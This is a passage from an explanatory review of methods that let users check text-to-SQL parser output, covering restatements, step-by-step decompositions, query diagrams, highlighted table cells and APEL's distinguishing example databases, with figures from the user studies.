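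Every query in the training data is a correct translation of the sentence paired with it. People ask for students who own both a cat and a dog, but almost nobody asks for first names that occur among both cat owners and dog owners. If the parser wrongly writes the second query, the network may therefore restate it as the first request. That restatement hides the parser's error because it matches the user's question, so the user will approve the wrong query.

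Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme used a network of this kind in DidYouMean, the system behind the user study described in the opening section. The commands came from SMCalFlow, a collection of conversations with a digital assistant about calendar events and similar topics, paired with programs in a Lisp-like language. The network took a program and the previous turn of the conversation and wrote several versions of the user's command. The system kept the version from which the parser was most likely to reproduce the program.

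That selection step favours restatements that the parser translates into the same program. But the parser produced that program from the user's command, so a restatement that simply repeats the command can score well even if the parser translated the command wrongly.

The parser's confidence in the study's 100 programs was below 0.6 and spread evenly over that range. The annotators, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the preceding conversation, the command and the restatement, but not the program. All three annotators agreed on 79 of the 100 examples.

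The annotators caught 45% of the wrong programs and accepted nearly all of the right ones. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme compared this with running every program, and with running only those for which the parser's confidence was above a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.40, which worked best on their full validation data.

| What the system does | Programs executed | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
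| Executes everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Applies the threshold, asks nobody | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Executes programs whose restatement users accept | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| Parses the accepted restatement afresh and executes the new program | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The threshold took no one's time and let through far fewer wrong programs than the annotators did, but it also blocked about half of the right ones. With the annotators, 15 more right programs ran, along with 21 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong program does. On F0.5, a combined score that gives extra weight to avoiding wrong programs, the threshold got 0.50 and the annotators 0.51. The threshold's coverage of 32% mostly reflects how the sample was drawn, since about a third of the range from 0 to 0.6 lies above 0.40. Coverage would be higher in normal use, where many more programs have high confidence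 scores.

In the last row of the table, the system parses the accepted restatement as if the user had typed it. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme suggest that this can remove typos and other quirks of the original command. Parsing the restatement cut wrong programs from 37 to 28 and raised the F0.5 score to 0.62. The paper's headline result, a 58% reduction in wrong programs, compares these 28 with the original 67. Human checking alone reduced wrong programs by 45%, and the second parse accounts for the rest.

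The second attempt also helps explain why people missed some errors. The number of executed programs stayed at 68, so at least nine wrong programs must have become correct. In each of those cases, the network had generated a sentence from a wrong program that the parser could nevertheless translate correctly. The annotators had good reason to accept these sentences, which probably did mean the same as the command. The 45% detection rate therefore understates how carefully people read, because some of the errors did not appear in the sentences they were shown.

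A system could use such mismatches to detect errors before it asks the user for confirmation. If a restatement parses to a different program from the one it was meant to describe, then the restatement, the program or the second parse is faulty. If the system instead runs the new program, as DidYouMean does in this setting, the user has approved a sentence but has never seen a description of the program that runs.

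### Offering several restatements

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also tested whether people could pick the right restatement from a list. They took another 100 programs, this time from the parser's whole range of confidence, and showed annotators up to ten restatements of each, with the parser's confidence beside them. Annotators could rewrite the command if no restatement was adequate. The system then parsed the chosen or rewritten sentence.

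The annotators rewrote seven commands and chose from the list for the other 93. The parser's first choice was right for 54 of those and wrong for 39. The annotators corrected five of the wrong choices but replaced four of the right ones with wrong programs, a net gain of one correct program.

Annotators did worst when the parser was moderately confident. In many of their mistakes, they were choosing between restatements that seemed to mean the same thing but described slightly different programs, so they could only guess. A longer list gives users a better chance of finding the right program only if the restatements show how the programs differ.

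### Explanations by language models

A large language model can restate SQL without any special training, so the result depends on the prompt. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025) gives the model the schema and a query, with instructions to write questions that "describe the purpose and output of the SQL query". That is reasonable for generating test questions from queries known to be correct, but the word "purpose" is risky for confirmation because the SQL doesn't contain a purpose and the model has to guess one. For the wrong pets query, the obvious guess is that somebody wants students with both kinds of pet. Instructions to list the values the query compares would be more likely to produce a restatement that mentions the first names.

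The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends attaching a short explanation to each clause so that users don't have to read the SQL. One explanation might be that the condition `year = 2023` came from the words "in 2023" in the question. This could help users notice a word that the parser has ignored, such as "second" in the question about mountains. It would help less with the pets query, because "cat", "dog" and "first name" all have matching clauses and the error is in how the query combines them.

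Explaining a query is different from explaining how a model came to write it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) studied the second kind of explanation, though in question answering rather than SQL. It tested whether the concepts a model mentioned in its explanations were the ones that most affected its answers. The explanations could be plausible but unfaithful, which may make users too confident in the answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation.

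For restatements, this separation is fairly easy because the query fully specifies what the database will do. A system can give a second model the SQL and the schema but withhold the user's question, so that the model can't copy the question or favor an earlier answer of its own. The model can still guess what users usually mean by a query of that form, as the DidYouMean network sometimes seems to have done without seeing the current command.

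*BenchPress* (2025) describes a tool for writing descriptions of SQL with a language model's help, and includes an automatic test of whether the descriptions are faithful. A model tries to reproduce the SQL from the description alone, and the researchers grade the result against the original on a five-level scale. The tool's descriptions received the top grade more often than those from the other conditions. Koutrika and colleagues ran a similar test with experts instead of a model.

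It could also catch the error in the pets example. If the wrong query was restated as "first names of students who own a cat and a dog", a capable model would probably turn that sentence into the correct query, which would not match the wrong one. But a system that compared only the queries' results would miss the mismatch unless a cat owner and a dog owner in the database shared a first name.

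## Showing a query as steps, diagrams and highlighted data

A one-sentence restatement of a complicated query tends to be either hard to read or smooth enough to hide a mistake. Decomposition shows the query as a sequence of smaller steps, often with each step's result, so the user can judge each short description separately. Other interfaces draw the query as a diagram or highlight the table cells it uses.

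### Taking a nested query apart

The correct pets query is nested, which means it contains smaller queries, called subqueries, and uses their results. To decompose it, a system describes and runs the innermost subqueries first, then refers to their results when it describes the next part.

Suppose the database holds three students. Alice Jones (student 1) owns a dog, Alice Smith (student 2) owns a cat, and Ben Okoro (student 3) owns one of each. The two pets queries then break down like this:

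| Step | Correct query | Result | Wrong query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the student numbers of cat owners | 2, 3 | Find the first names of cat owners | Alice, Ben |
| 2 | Find the student numbers of dog owners | 1, 3 | Find the first names of dog owners | Alice, Ben |
| 3 | Keep the numbers in both results | 3 | Keep the names in both results | Alice, Ben |
| 4 | Find the first names of students with those numbers | Ben | | |

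The two queries already differ in the first step, but the results help less than the descriptions. Both of the wrong query's lists contain "Alice", and nothing in them shows that these are two different people, so the user has to realise what can go wrong when a query compares names. The mistake would be easier to spot if the interface also showed the full rows from before the query kept only the first names, because one list would then contain Alice Smith and the other Alice Jones.

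Eyal and colleagues designed a query language, QPL (Query Plan Language), that consists of such steps. It has nine operators, and each does one job, such as scanning a table, filtering rows or joining two earlier results. Every step can run on its own, which is often not true of a fragment of SQL. The steps come from the execution plan, the series of operations that a database engine works out before it runs a query. A language model can then describe the steps in English. Suppose a user wants to know the official language of the country that has Beatrix as its head of state. The description goes roughly like this:

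1. Scan `country` and retrieve the code of the country whose head of state is Beatrix.
2. Scan `countrylanguage` and retrieve the country codes, the languages and whether each language is official.
3. Keep only the official languages from step 2.
4. Join steps 1 and 3 on the country code and retrieve the language.

A system can also split the user's question into steps without looking at the query. One existing tool that does this produced a nonsensical second step, "return the official language spoken in the official language of #1". Even a sensible decomposition can't reveal a mistake in the query, and neither could McKeown's restatements in the 1980s.

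The four software engineers who judged only 34% of SQL queries correctly also judged queries in QPL. The experiment used 22 hard queries, half of them wrong, though the caption of the results table gives the total as 20. Each engineer saw half of the queries in QPL and half in SQL.

| | QPL | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| All queries: judged correctly | 67% | 34% |
| Wrong queries: rejected | 53% | 50% |
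| Right queries: accepted | 79% | 25% |
| Average time per query | 123 s | 132 s |

Eyal and colleagues report a p value below 0.06 for the overall difference, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Non-experts detected incorrect queries at almost the same rate in QPL (53%) as in SQL (50%), although the paper claims they did better in QPL. Nearly all of the gain came from correct queries, which the engineers mostly rejected when they read them in SQL.

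With SQL, the engineers accepted 25% of the right queries and 50% of the wrong ones, so their approval made a query less likely to be right. With QPL, they accepted 79% of the right queries and 47% of the wrong ones. That made them 1.7 times as likely to accept a right query as a wrong one, the same ratio as for the crowd workers who judged DidYouMean's restatements. But four engineers are too few to settle the matter, and they read the QPL code itself, so the experiment didn't test whether the English version helps people who can't program.

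### DIY and STEPS

*DIY* (Narechania and colleagues, 2021) describes Debug-It-Yourself, a three-part interface for people without SQL expertise. The first part links words in the question to parts of the query. If the parser has linked "name" to a column of last names, the user can choose the column of first names from a drop-down menu instead. The second part shows a small sample of relevant rows from the database. The third explains the query and shows the result of each step on the sample.

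With only a few rows, users can work out the answer by hand and compare it with the system's. They can also edit the rows. In the three-student example, someone who changed Alice Smith's first name to Carol would see "Alice" disappear from the wrong query's result, although Alice Jones still owned the same dog. But users would think to try this only if they already suspected a problem with names.

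Narechania and colleagues tested DIY in an exploratory study with 12 users. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that participants checked queries by inspecting the steps and editing the sample data, and that some struggled to follow the explanations of joins. The study helped its designers understand how people debug a query, but it was too small and open-ended to establish how many errors DIY helps users catch.

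Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *SQLucid* that users in two studies of DIY were confused when results on the sample didn't match those on the full database. The menus also let users replace one table, column or value with another, but not add a join or a grouping that the parser left out.

STEPS lets users correct a query by editing its explanation. It uses fixed grammatical rules to turn each clause of the query into a numbered English sentence. When a user changes a sentence, a separate model translates it into a SQL clause, which STEPS merges into the existing query. The rest of the query stays the same, so a repair is less likely to break something elsewhere. The model's clause exactly matches the correct one 90.6% of the time, so users still need to check the result of their edit.

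Ipeirotis and Zheng mention a user study of STEPS with 24 participants. In a pilot study for its successor, SQLucid, three more people each did five tasks with STEPS. They found it tedious to look up the tables and columns mentioned in the sentences, and had trouble understanding joins.

### How SQLucid links sentences to data

SQLucid keeps the sentences and the editing from STEPS and adds two features. When the user hovers over a column name in the explanation, the interface opens the right table and highlights that column in yellow. When the user clicks a step's number, the interface shows the result up to that point.

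To get an intermediate result, SQLucid builds a temporary query from the chosen step and all the earlier ones, and fills any gaps with placeholders. Take a query for the lowest price of a flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu:

| Step the user clicks | Temporary query | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the `flight` table | `SELECT * FROM flight` | Every flight |
| 2. Keep flights from Los Angeles to Honolulu | The same, with a `WHERE` clause for the two cities | Only those flights |
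| 3. Return the lowest price | The same conditions, with `SELECT MIN(price)` | One number |

The placeholder `SELECT *` means "all columns", so in the pets example, a user who clicked on the step that keeps cat owners would see surnames as well as first names. SQLucid also runs the temporary queries on the entire database, which avoids the mismatches that confused DIY's users, but an intermediate result may have thousands of rows, too many to check by hand.

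Tian and colleagues illustrate the system with an imagined user who is interested in the top destination for the first quarter of 2022 and asks which airport sends the most flights there. In the two-part explanation, the first query finds the most popular destination, and the second finds the airport with the most flights to it. The user notices that the first query includes only January and ignores the year. She changes "January" to "between January and March", adds a step for 2022 and accepts the new answer.

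But the second query has no step about dates, so it counts every flight to that destination in the database. If the user wanted the airport with the most flights there during that quarter, the corrected query is still wrong. The first query's mistake was easier to spot because the word "January" was on the screen, whereas the second query's mistake is a missing step.

Tian and colleagues argue that missing steps are easy to recognise. In their example, the user asks for average grades for each year, but the query fails to group students by year, so the user gets one average instead of several. In the flight example, though, the result is the name of an airport either way.

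### SQLucid's user studies

Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with DIY and with MISP, which asks users multiple-choice questions about parts of a query. They recruited 30 people at a university. Fifteen had never used SQL, ten knew the basics, and five could write it fluently. Everyone used all three tools, in random order, and had ten minutes with each to attempt eight tasks from Spider, two from each of its four difficulty levels. For each task, participants read a description, typed a question of their own, and then checked and corrected the query.

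| | SQLucid | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Completed tasks that were correct | 85% | 67% | 56% |
| Correct tasks, out of 8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Tasks skipped | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| Confidence in the query, out of 7 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

The percentages in the second row leave out tasks that participants skipped or didn't reach. Subtracting each percentage from 100% gives the rate of silent errors. When participants believed they had finished a task, the query was wrong 15% of the time with SQLucid, 33% with DIY and 44% with MISP.

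The recordings give a rough idea of how many errors people repaired. With each tool, the parser's first query was right in about half of tasks. If that was also true of the completed tasks, and nobody broke a correct query, participants repaired about 70% of the wrong first queries with SQLucid, 34% with DIY and 12% with MISP. These estimates are probably too high, because people are more likely to skip a task when the first query is wrong. They also don't count errors that people noticed but couldn't repair.

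The comparison has limits. Tian and colleagues rebuilt the interfaces of DIY and MISP in SQLucid's visual style and gave all three tools the same parser. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant SQLucid's developers built the versions it beat. *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found no significant advantage for DIY, SQLVis or MISP over editing the SQL directly. Three of SQLucid's four authors also worked on that study.

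People who had never used SQL completed 5.4 tasks correctly with SQLucid and 3.3 with DIY, while experts completed 5.9 and 3.8. Tian and colleagues also conclude that SQLucid narrows the gap between the two groups, but the gap was half a task with either tool, so it narrowed only in relative terms.

A second study tested which features mattered. Eight people used four versions of SQLucid, with the same kinds of task and the same time limit.

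| Version | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Completed tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| Sentences and highlighting | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| Sentences and intermediate results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| All features | 6.4 | 84.3% |

People worked faster with both extra features, but their accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, or about one task across all eight participants. Most of SQLucid's accuracy seems to come from the plain sentences and the ability to edit them.

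Confidence, however, differed significantly between the versions and was highest with all the features. One participant said the sentences-only version "might be correct, but I question my understanding". Such doubts are reasonable when a query might be wrong. If highlighting and intermediate results remove these doubts but few of the errors, users may trust the system more than they should.

Tian and colleagues estimated an upper bound on performance by having the paper's first author do 100 tasks with no time limit. He got 89% of them right. They attributed five of the failures to misunderstandings. In one, the query searched for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored it as "France". So even someone who knew the system thoroughly could miss a mismatch between ordinary wording and the stored values.

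### Drawing the query

A diagram can show how the parts of a query fit together without putting them in a sequence. Leventidis, Zhang and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *QueryVis* with a query that finds people with a unique taste in beer, meaning that nobody else likes exactly the same beers. The request is short, but the SQL is long because SQL has no direct way to write "for all". The programmer has to turn "likes all the same beers" into "there is no beer that one likes and the other doesn't". The resulting query uses the same table six times, with conditions nested three levels deep.

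QueryVis draws a box for each use of a table and lists the relevant columns inside it. A filter such as "pet type is cat" goes in the box beside its column. Lines connect the columns that a join compares, and the label `<>` on a line means the two values must differ. A dashed frame around a box means "there is no", and a double frame means "for all". The reader starts at a box marked `SELECT` and follows the arrows. For the beer query, one path means "find a drinker for whom there is no other drinker such that the first likes every beer the other likes". A second path adds the reverse condition, that the other drinker likes every beer the first likes.

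Miedema and Fletcher (2021) designed *SQLVis* for people who are learning to write SQL, so it draws tables, joins and filters as a graph that follows the query as the learner wrote it. Leventidis and colleagues designed QueryVis to show the query's logic instead, and they criticise an earlier system because its diagram changed when a programmer wrote the same query in a different way. Showing the logic is more useful for people who want to know whether a query matches their question, because writing the same logic differently doesn't change the answer.

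Northeastern University's *A Tutorial on Visual Representations of Relational Queries* proposes diagrams as a way for users to tell whether a machine has answered the "right" query. Leventidis and colleagues prove that two queries with different logic never produce the same QueryVis diagram. If a parser wrote the wrong pets query as a join, for example, the diagram would have a line between two columns of first names instead of student numbers. Someone who could read the notation would at least be able to see the mistake.

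Leventidis and colleagues recruited 42 SQL users on Mechanical Turk to test whether people could read the diagrams. After a tutorial of two or three minutes, participants worked out the meaning of queries from SQL, from diagrams or from both. They were 20% faster with diagrams alone than with SQL alone (p < 0.001). They also made 21% fewer errors with diagrams alone (p = 0.15) and 17% fewer with both (p = 0.16) than with SQL alone, but chance could explain either difference.

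The gain in speed is good evidence that SQL users can interpret a query faster after a few minutes of training. People may also be more willing to check queries if checking takes less time. But the gain in speed doesn't show that they would catch more wrong queries. Participants had no question of their own to compare with the query, and all of them already knew how joins and filters work. Even an unambiguous diagram may confuse someone who has never seen a join.

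### Highlighting the cells a query uses

*Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (Berant, Deutch and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that explains a query by highlighting data in the user's table. The highlights show the result's provenance, meaning which data it came from. The system answers questions about single tables from web pages, so the whole explanation can often fit on one screen.

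One example asks for the difference between Fiji's and Tonga's total medal counts, which are 130 and 20. The system marks cells at three levels:

| Mark | Which cells get it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured | The query's output, or the values used to calculate it | 130 and 20 |
| Framed | The coloured cells, and any others that a subquery picks out on the way | Also "Fiji" and "Tonga" |
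| Lit | Every cell in the columns that the query uses | All of the Nation and Total columns |

Each level contains the one above it, so the coloured cells (P<sub>O</sub>), framed cells (P<sub>E</sub>) and lit cells (P<sub>C</sub>) satisfy P<sub>O</sub> ⊆ P<sub>E</sub> ⊆ P<sub>C</sub>. The program finds these cells by splitting the query into subqueries, running each one and collecting the cells it returns. If the query calculates a value such as a maximum or a count, the program adds the operation's name to the column heading. If the table is too large to display, the program picks one example row for each level, or two for the coloured level when the query subtracts one value from another.

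Highlights can expose a wrong query that happens to return the right answer. In one example, the question is what was the last year a football team played in the USL A-League, and the answer is 2004. The correct query takes the latest year among the rows for that league. A wrong candidate takes the earliest year among the rows with the team's best result in the Open Cup, a different competition, and also returns 2004. The highlights show the difference, because the correct query uses the League column and the wrong one uses the Open Cup column.

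Conversely, queries with different meanings can have identical highlights. In a table of footballers, one query asks for values in the Games column that are more than 4. Another asks for values that are at least 5 and less than 17. The visible values are 3, 4, 6, 2, 6 and 5, so both queries return 6, 6 and 5. They also use the same column, so all three levels of highlighting are identical. The highlights show which cells the query selects from this table, but not the condition that selected them. If the table later gained a player with 20 games, only the first query would include him.

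For this reason, Berant and colleagues put a sentence beside each highlighted table. The sentences, such as "maximum value in column Year where Country is Greece", come from templates and are a little clumsy, but they state the condition.

### Choosing among seven candidates

Berant and colleagues tested the explanations with 35 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker got 20 questions, for 700 trials with 405 different questions. For each question, the worker saw the parser's seven best candidate queries in random order, each explained by a sentence and a highlighted table, and chose the correct one or "None". Workers made the right choice in 78.4% of trials. They failed when they saw only the formal queries.

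A correct query was among the seven candidates in only 56% of trials, so no one choosing from the list could score higher than that. The parser's first choice was correct in 37.1% of trials, and the workers' choice in 44.6%. Using the parser's first choice whenever a worker answered "None" raised the workers' score to 48.7%. When Berant and colleagues checked 100 questions with no correct query in the top seven, only five had one in the top fourteen, so a longer list would have helped little.

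These percentages count a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. The published figures also make it possible to work out roughly how often each method would have run a wrong query:

| What the system runs | Right query | Wrong query | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser's first choice | 260 | 440 | 0 |
| The worker's choice, or nothing after "None" | 312 | 71–122 | 266–317 |
| The worker's choice, or the parser's first choice after "None" | 341 | 359 | 0 |

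Workers made the right choice in about 549 trials. They picked a correct query in 312 of these, which leaves about 237 in which they recognised that all seven candidates were wrong. That is about 77% of the 308 trials with no correct candidate. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty about how often workers answered "None" when a correct query was on the list.

The combined method gained 29 right answers because it overruled workers who had said "None" by mistake. It also overruled workers in the 237 trials where "None" was correct, and ran a wrong query each time. With the combined method, 51% of the queries that the system ran would be wrong, compared with 19–28% if the system had accepted "None". The combined method makes sense only when a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer.

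To test the highlights, Berant and colleagues gave 20 questions each to two groups of ten workers. One group saw sentences and highlights, and the other saw only sentences. The groups were equally accurate, but the average time was 34% lower with highlights (16.2 minutes, compared with 24.7) and the median was 20% lower (16.6 minutes, compared with 20.7). In groups this small, one or two slow workers can shift the average a lot, so the median is probably a better guide. Workers with highlights took an average of about seven seconds per candidate, enough to glance at the cells and read a short sentence.

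This fits with the smaller SQLucid study, where highlighting saved time but hardly affected accuracy. The sentence contains the full condition, so a careful reader can reach the same decision without the highlights. The highlights help readers quickly dismiss candidates that use the wrong cells. One candidate for the question of how many more ships sank in Lake Huron than in Lake Erie compared Huron with Lake Superior, and the frames around the wrong lake made this easy to see.

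### Training on the users' choices

Berant and colleagues also used workers' choices to improve the parser. The original training data paired each question with its answer but not with a query. Training therefore rewarded any query that returned the right answer, including the one about the Open Cup. Once workers had marked the correct queries for a question, training rewarded only those.

In formal terms, the parser gives each candidate query z a probability p(z) for a given question and table. Training increases this sum:

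∑ r(z) · p(z)

With answers alone, r(z) is 1 for every query that returns the right answer and 0 for the others. With the workers' annotations, r(z) is 1 only for the queries they marked as correct.

Three workers looked at each question, and Berant and colleagues kept a query only if at least two of the workers had marked it. This produced 2,068 annotated questions, 1,650 for training and 418 for testing. The researchers repeated the experiment with three splits of the data and averaged the results.

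| Training questions | With answers only | With 1,650 annotations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,650 | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| 11,000 | 49.5% | 51.6% |

On the smaller set, the annotations raised correctness by eight points. The parser trained on 1,650 annotated questions did about as well as one trained on 11,000 questions with answers only. Adding the annotations to the full set added a further 2.1 points. People who couldn't read the query language had therefore produced useful training data for it, a task that had previously required experts.

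However, the test questions came from the same workers. A question entered the test set only if at least two workers agreed on one of the parser's top seven candidates, so the set left out questions that the parser couldn't handle at all. And if workers tended to make the same mistake, the parser could score well by learning to repeat it.

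## Choosing between outputs instead of reading programs

A distinguishing input is a small example database on which two candidate queries return different outputs. It lets users judge a query by its output, without reading the query or a description of it. For example, Berant and colleagues' two football queries had identical highlights, but they would have returned different results if the table had included a player with 20 games. Anyone who understood the question could then have picked the right query.

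Zhong and colleagues built APEL on this idea, so that people who can't program could label training data for parsers. A parser generates candidate queries, and APEL constructs a tiny database on which their outputs differ. The user reads the original question, looks at the database and picks the right output from a list. APEL then works out which candidates the choice supports.

### Two students called Alice

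The three students from the previous section make a good distinguishing input for the pets queries:

| First name | Last name | Pets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Jones | dog |
| Alice | Smith | cat |
| Ben | Okoro | cat, dog |

The user sees the question "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets" and three options: "Alice, Ben", "Ben" and "none of the above". The wrong query returns "Alice, Ben", and the correct query returns "Ben". Zhong and colleagues' own version of this example has only two students, both named Alice, so the correct output is an empty list.

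Users only have to notice that Ben is the one student with both kinds of pet. They don't have to know what can go wrong when a query compares names. The database engine produces the outputs by running the queries, so smooth wording can't hide the error. But users have to work out the answer themselves, which takes more effort than agreeing with a sentence.

People have long used examples to query databases without writing code. *Generating Query Context for Relational Databases* (2026) traces the practice back to Zloof's query-by-example, in which users fill in an empty table with example values. Later systems inferred queries from example outputs, or from pairs of inputs and outputs. Good examples take time to invent, and users may not think of cases like the two Alices. APEL generates the database itself, so users only have to choose an output.

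### How much one answer counts

APEL could discard every candidate that disagrees with the user's choice, but then a single slip could eliminate the right query. It uses Bayes' rule instead:

p<sub>new</sub>(s) ∝ p<sub>old</sub>(s) × P(answer | s is right)

Here s is a candidate query, and p(s) is the probability that it is right. The last term depends on how reliable users are. Zhong and colleagues assumed that a user knows the right output with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random. With three options, the user picks the right one with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8, and each of the others with probability 0.1.

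Suppose the parser gives the wrong pets query a probability of 0.6 and the correct one 0.4, and the user picks "Ben":

| | Wrong query | Correct query |
|---|---|---|
| Parser's estimate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chance of the answer "Ben" if this query is right | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product of the two | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Probability after one answer | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Probability after a second answer for the same query | 0.02 | 0.98 |

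Each answer multiplies the odds of the candidate it favors by eight. A mistaken answer and a correct one therefore cancel out, and a candidate that starts with a probability above 8/9 (about 0.89) stays ahead after one answer against it. If the user picks "none of the above", both candidates get the same factor of 0.1, so their odds don't change. This loses some information, because "none" may mean that the parser never proposed the right query. In Berant and colleagues' study, accepting that answer would have stopped many wrong queries from running.

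The increase from 0.84 to 0.98 is valid only if the two answers are independent. If the user has misread the question, a second answer may repeat the mistake, which would make 0.98 too high. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that earlier answers can influence later ones and suggest a richer model of user behaviour as future work.

The starting probabilities came from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Zhong and colleagues gave it 200 different prompts for each question and sampled 20 queries from each prompt. They grouped the queries that returned the same results on 1,000 random databases and kept the 16 largest groups. A group's share of the sample became its starting probability. Each prompt included expert-written SQL for other questions about the same database, so Codex had more help than it would have with a new database.

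### Finding a database worth showing

A good distinguishing input has to be informative and small. APEL measures its uncertainty about the right query by entropy:

H(p) = −∑ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Entropy is 0 when one query has all the probability. For two queries, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally likely. The expected information gain of a database i is the average reduction in entropy from the user's answer r:

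IG(i) = H(p) − ∑ P(r) × H(p after answer r)

In the pets example, the entropy starts at 0.97 bits, and the user's answer could change it as follows:

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice, Ben" | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| "Ben" | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| "None of the above" | 0.10 | 0.97 |

The average afterwards is 0.54 bits, so the expected gain is 0.43 bits. If the three students all had different first names, both queries would return "Ben" and the gain would be zero. A system can also use this measure to choose clarification questions about parts of a query, as in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025).

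APEL looks for the database with the highest expected gain among those with at most 30 records. There are far too many to check them all, so it uses a random search:

1. Generate many large random databases that fit the schema and keep the most informative one. Software testers use the same technique, called fuzzing, to find inputs that reveal bugs.
2. Delete a random 5% of the records. If the expected gain falls, try up to 20 different deletions and keep the best.
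3. Repeat the deletions, then choose the most informative database found within the size limit. If several are equally informative, take the smallest.
4. Run the whole search three times, keep the best result, and remove any tables and columns that no candidate uses.

Generating a database can produce strange data, such as a table that puts the United States in Asia. APEL therefore copies values from a real sample database, sometimes with small changes, and starts from that database's own records where possible. Very small databases can also make a question pointless, such as asking for the youngest person in a group of one, so APEL adds a few artificial candidate queries, such as a copy of a query without its "minimum" step. The search then favours databases on which that step changes the result.

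One of these precautions can keep APEL from showing users a database with two Alices. Repeated names can confuse users, so if every name in the sample database is different, APEL first looks for databases without repeated names. It allows a second Alice only if it can't find an informative database without one. When there are many candidates, APEL may always find some other difference to test and never test the one involving names.

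The search can also take several minutes to find a single database, and Zhong and colleagues used about 100 hours of processor time to prepare databases for 240 questions in advance. That is acceptable for labelling training data, but too slow for someone waiting for an answer from a live system.

They first tested the search with a simulated user who always chose the output of Spider's reference query. On 524 questions, accuracy rose from 72% with Codex alone to 91%, out of a possible 94%. The simulated user made an average of 1.8 choices per question, on databases with about 10 records in total. A single choice raised accuracy to 86% on Spider's own databases, which averaged 33,295 records, but only to 81% on APEL's, so one small database was less informative than one huge one. APEL did better overall because it could ask for up to three choices, each on a database small enough to read.

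A second simulation tested the choice of input more directly, using regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of text and reject others. Informative strings raised accuracy from 64% to 77%, the highest possible with those candidates. Strings that only tested the parser's first choice raised it to 68%.

### Eleven people who had never used SQL

Zhong and colleagues then recruited 11 university students with no computer science degree or SQL experience. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial and worked through 240 Spider questions in batches of 30. They earned a bonus for accurate answers. On average, 2.5 students looked at each question, and each made 1.84 choices about it. The databases had about eight records. A batch took one to two hours, or two to four minutes per question.

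The students chose the right output 72% of the time. If they had behaved as the 0.7 model assumed, the figure would have been at least 74%, so the assumption was only slightly optimistic. Zhong and colleagues later refined the model by estimating separate error rates for each student and each database. They estimated these rates without the correct answers, using how well the students' choices agreed with each other and with Codex.

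The results below use a corrected set of reference queries. "Extra hard" is Spider's own label for its most difficult questions.

| Share of questions with a correct query | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| After one student's choices | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| After all students' choices | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
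| Spider's original expert labels | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| At least one correct candidate | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The students raised accuracy by 16 points overall and by 30 points on hard questions. This is strong evidence that people can help choose between programs they can't read. But they could choose only among Codex's candidates, and 12% of questions had no correct candidate. Among the extra hard questions, 31% had none, and final accuracy was only 47%.

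The second row is more relevant to a live system than the third, because a database user usually has no colleagues to answer the same questions. One student's choices raised accuracy by eight points, half the gain from the group. On easy questions, they lowered it from 78% to 75%. This version of APEL discarded every candidate that conflicted with the student's choices, so a slip could remove a correct query that Codex had ranked first. Lowering the probability of those candidates instead of discarding them might have avoided some of these losses. As parsers improve, more questions will resemble the easy ones, and it will become more important to prevent a single answer from removing a query that the parser ranks first with high confidence.

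The simulated user recovered 91 of 94 possible points, while the students recovered 75 of 88. The two tests used different sets of questions and references, but the comparison suggests that the students' choices limited accuracy more than the databases did.

The students also had help that an ordinary user would not have. The tutorial warned them that two people can share a name, which is the trap in the pets example. The interface highlighted matching values when a student moved the mouse over a cell, and could merge linked tables into one.

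### Mistakes in the experts' labels

APEL also exposed errors that database experts had made when they wrote Spider's reference queries. The 61 corrections to the 240 references include these types:

| Question | What the expert's query does | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is the youngest person?" | Sorts people by age and returns the first | Two people are equally young |
| "List singer names and number of concerts for each singer." | Joins singers to their concerts | A singer has given no concerts, so the query leaves them out |
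| "How many countries have a republic government form?" | Counts countries whose form is exactly "Republic" | A country's form is "Federal Republic" |

In the last error, a search for the exact text wrongly leaves out federal republics. This is the opposite of the error that counted Douglas Adams among the authors named Adam. The SQL looks reasonable in both cases, but a database with one federal republic, or one Douglas Adams, would make the choice obvious.

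Zhong and colleagues overstate their result when they describe their students as on a par with the experts. The experts wrote their queries without a parser's suggestions. They also preferred short, plausible SQL because the parsers of the time could learn it more easily, so some of their "errors" were simplifications.

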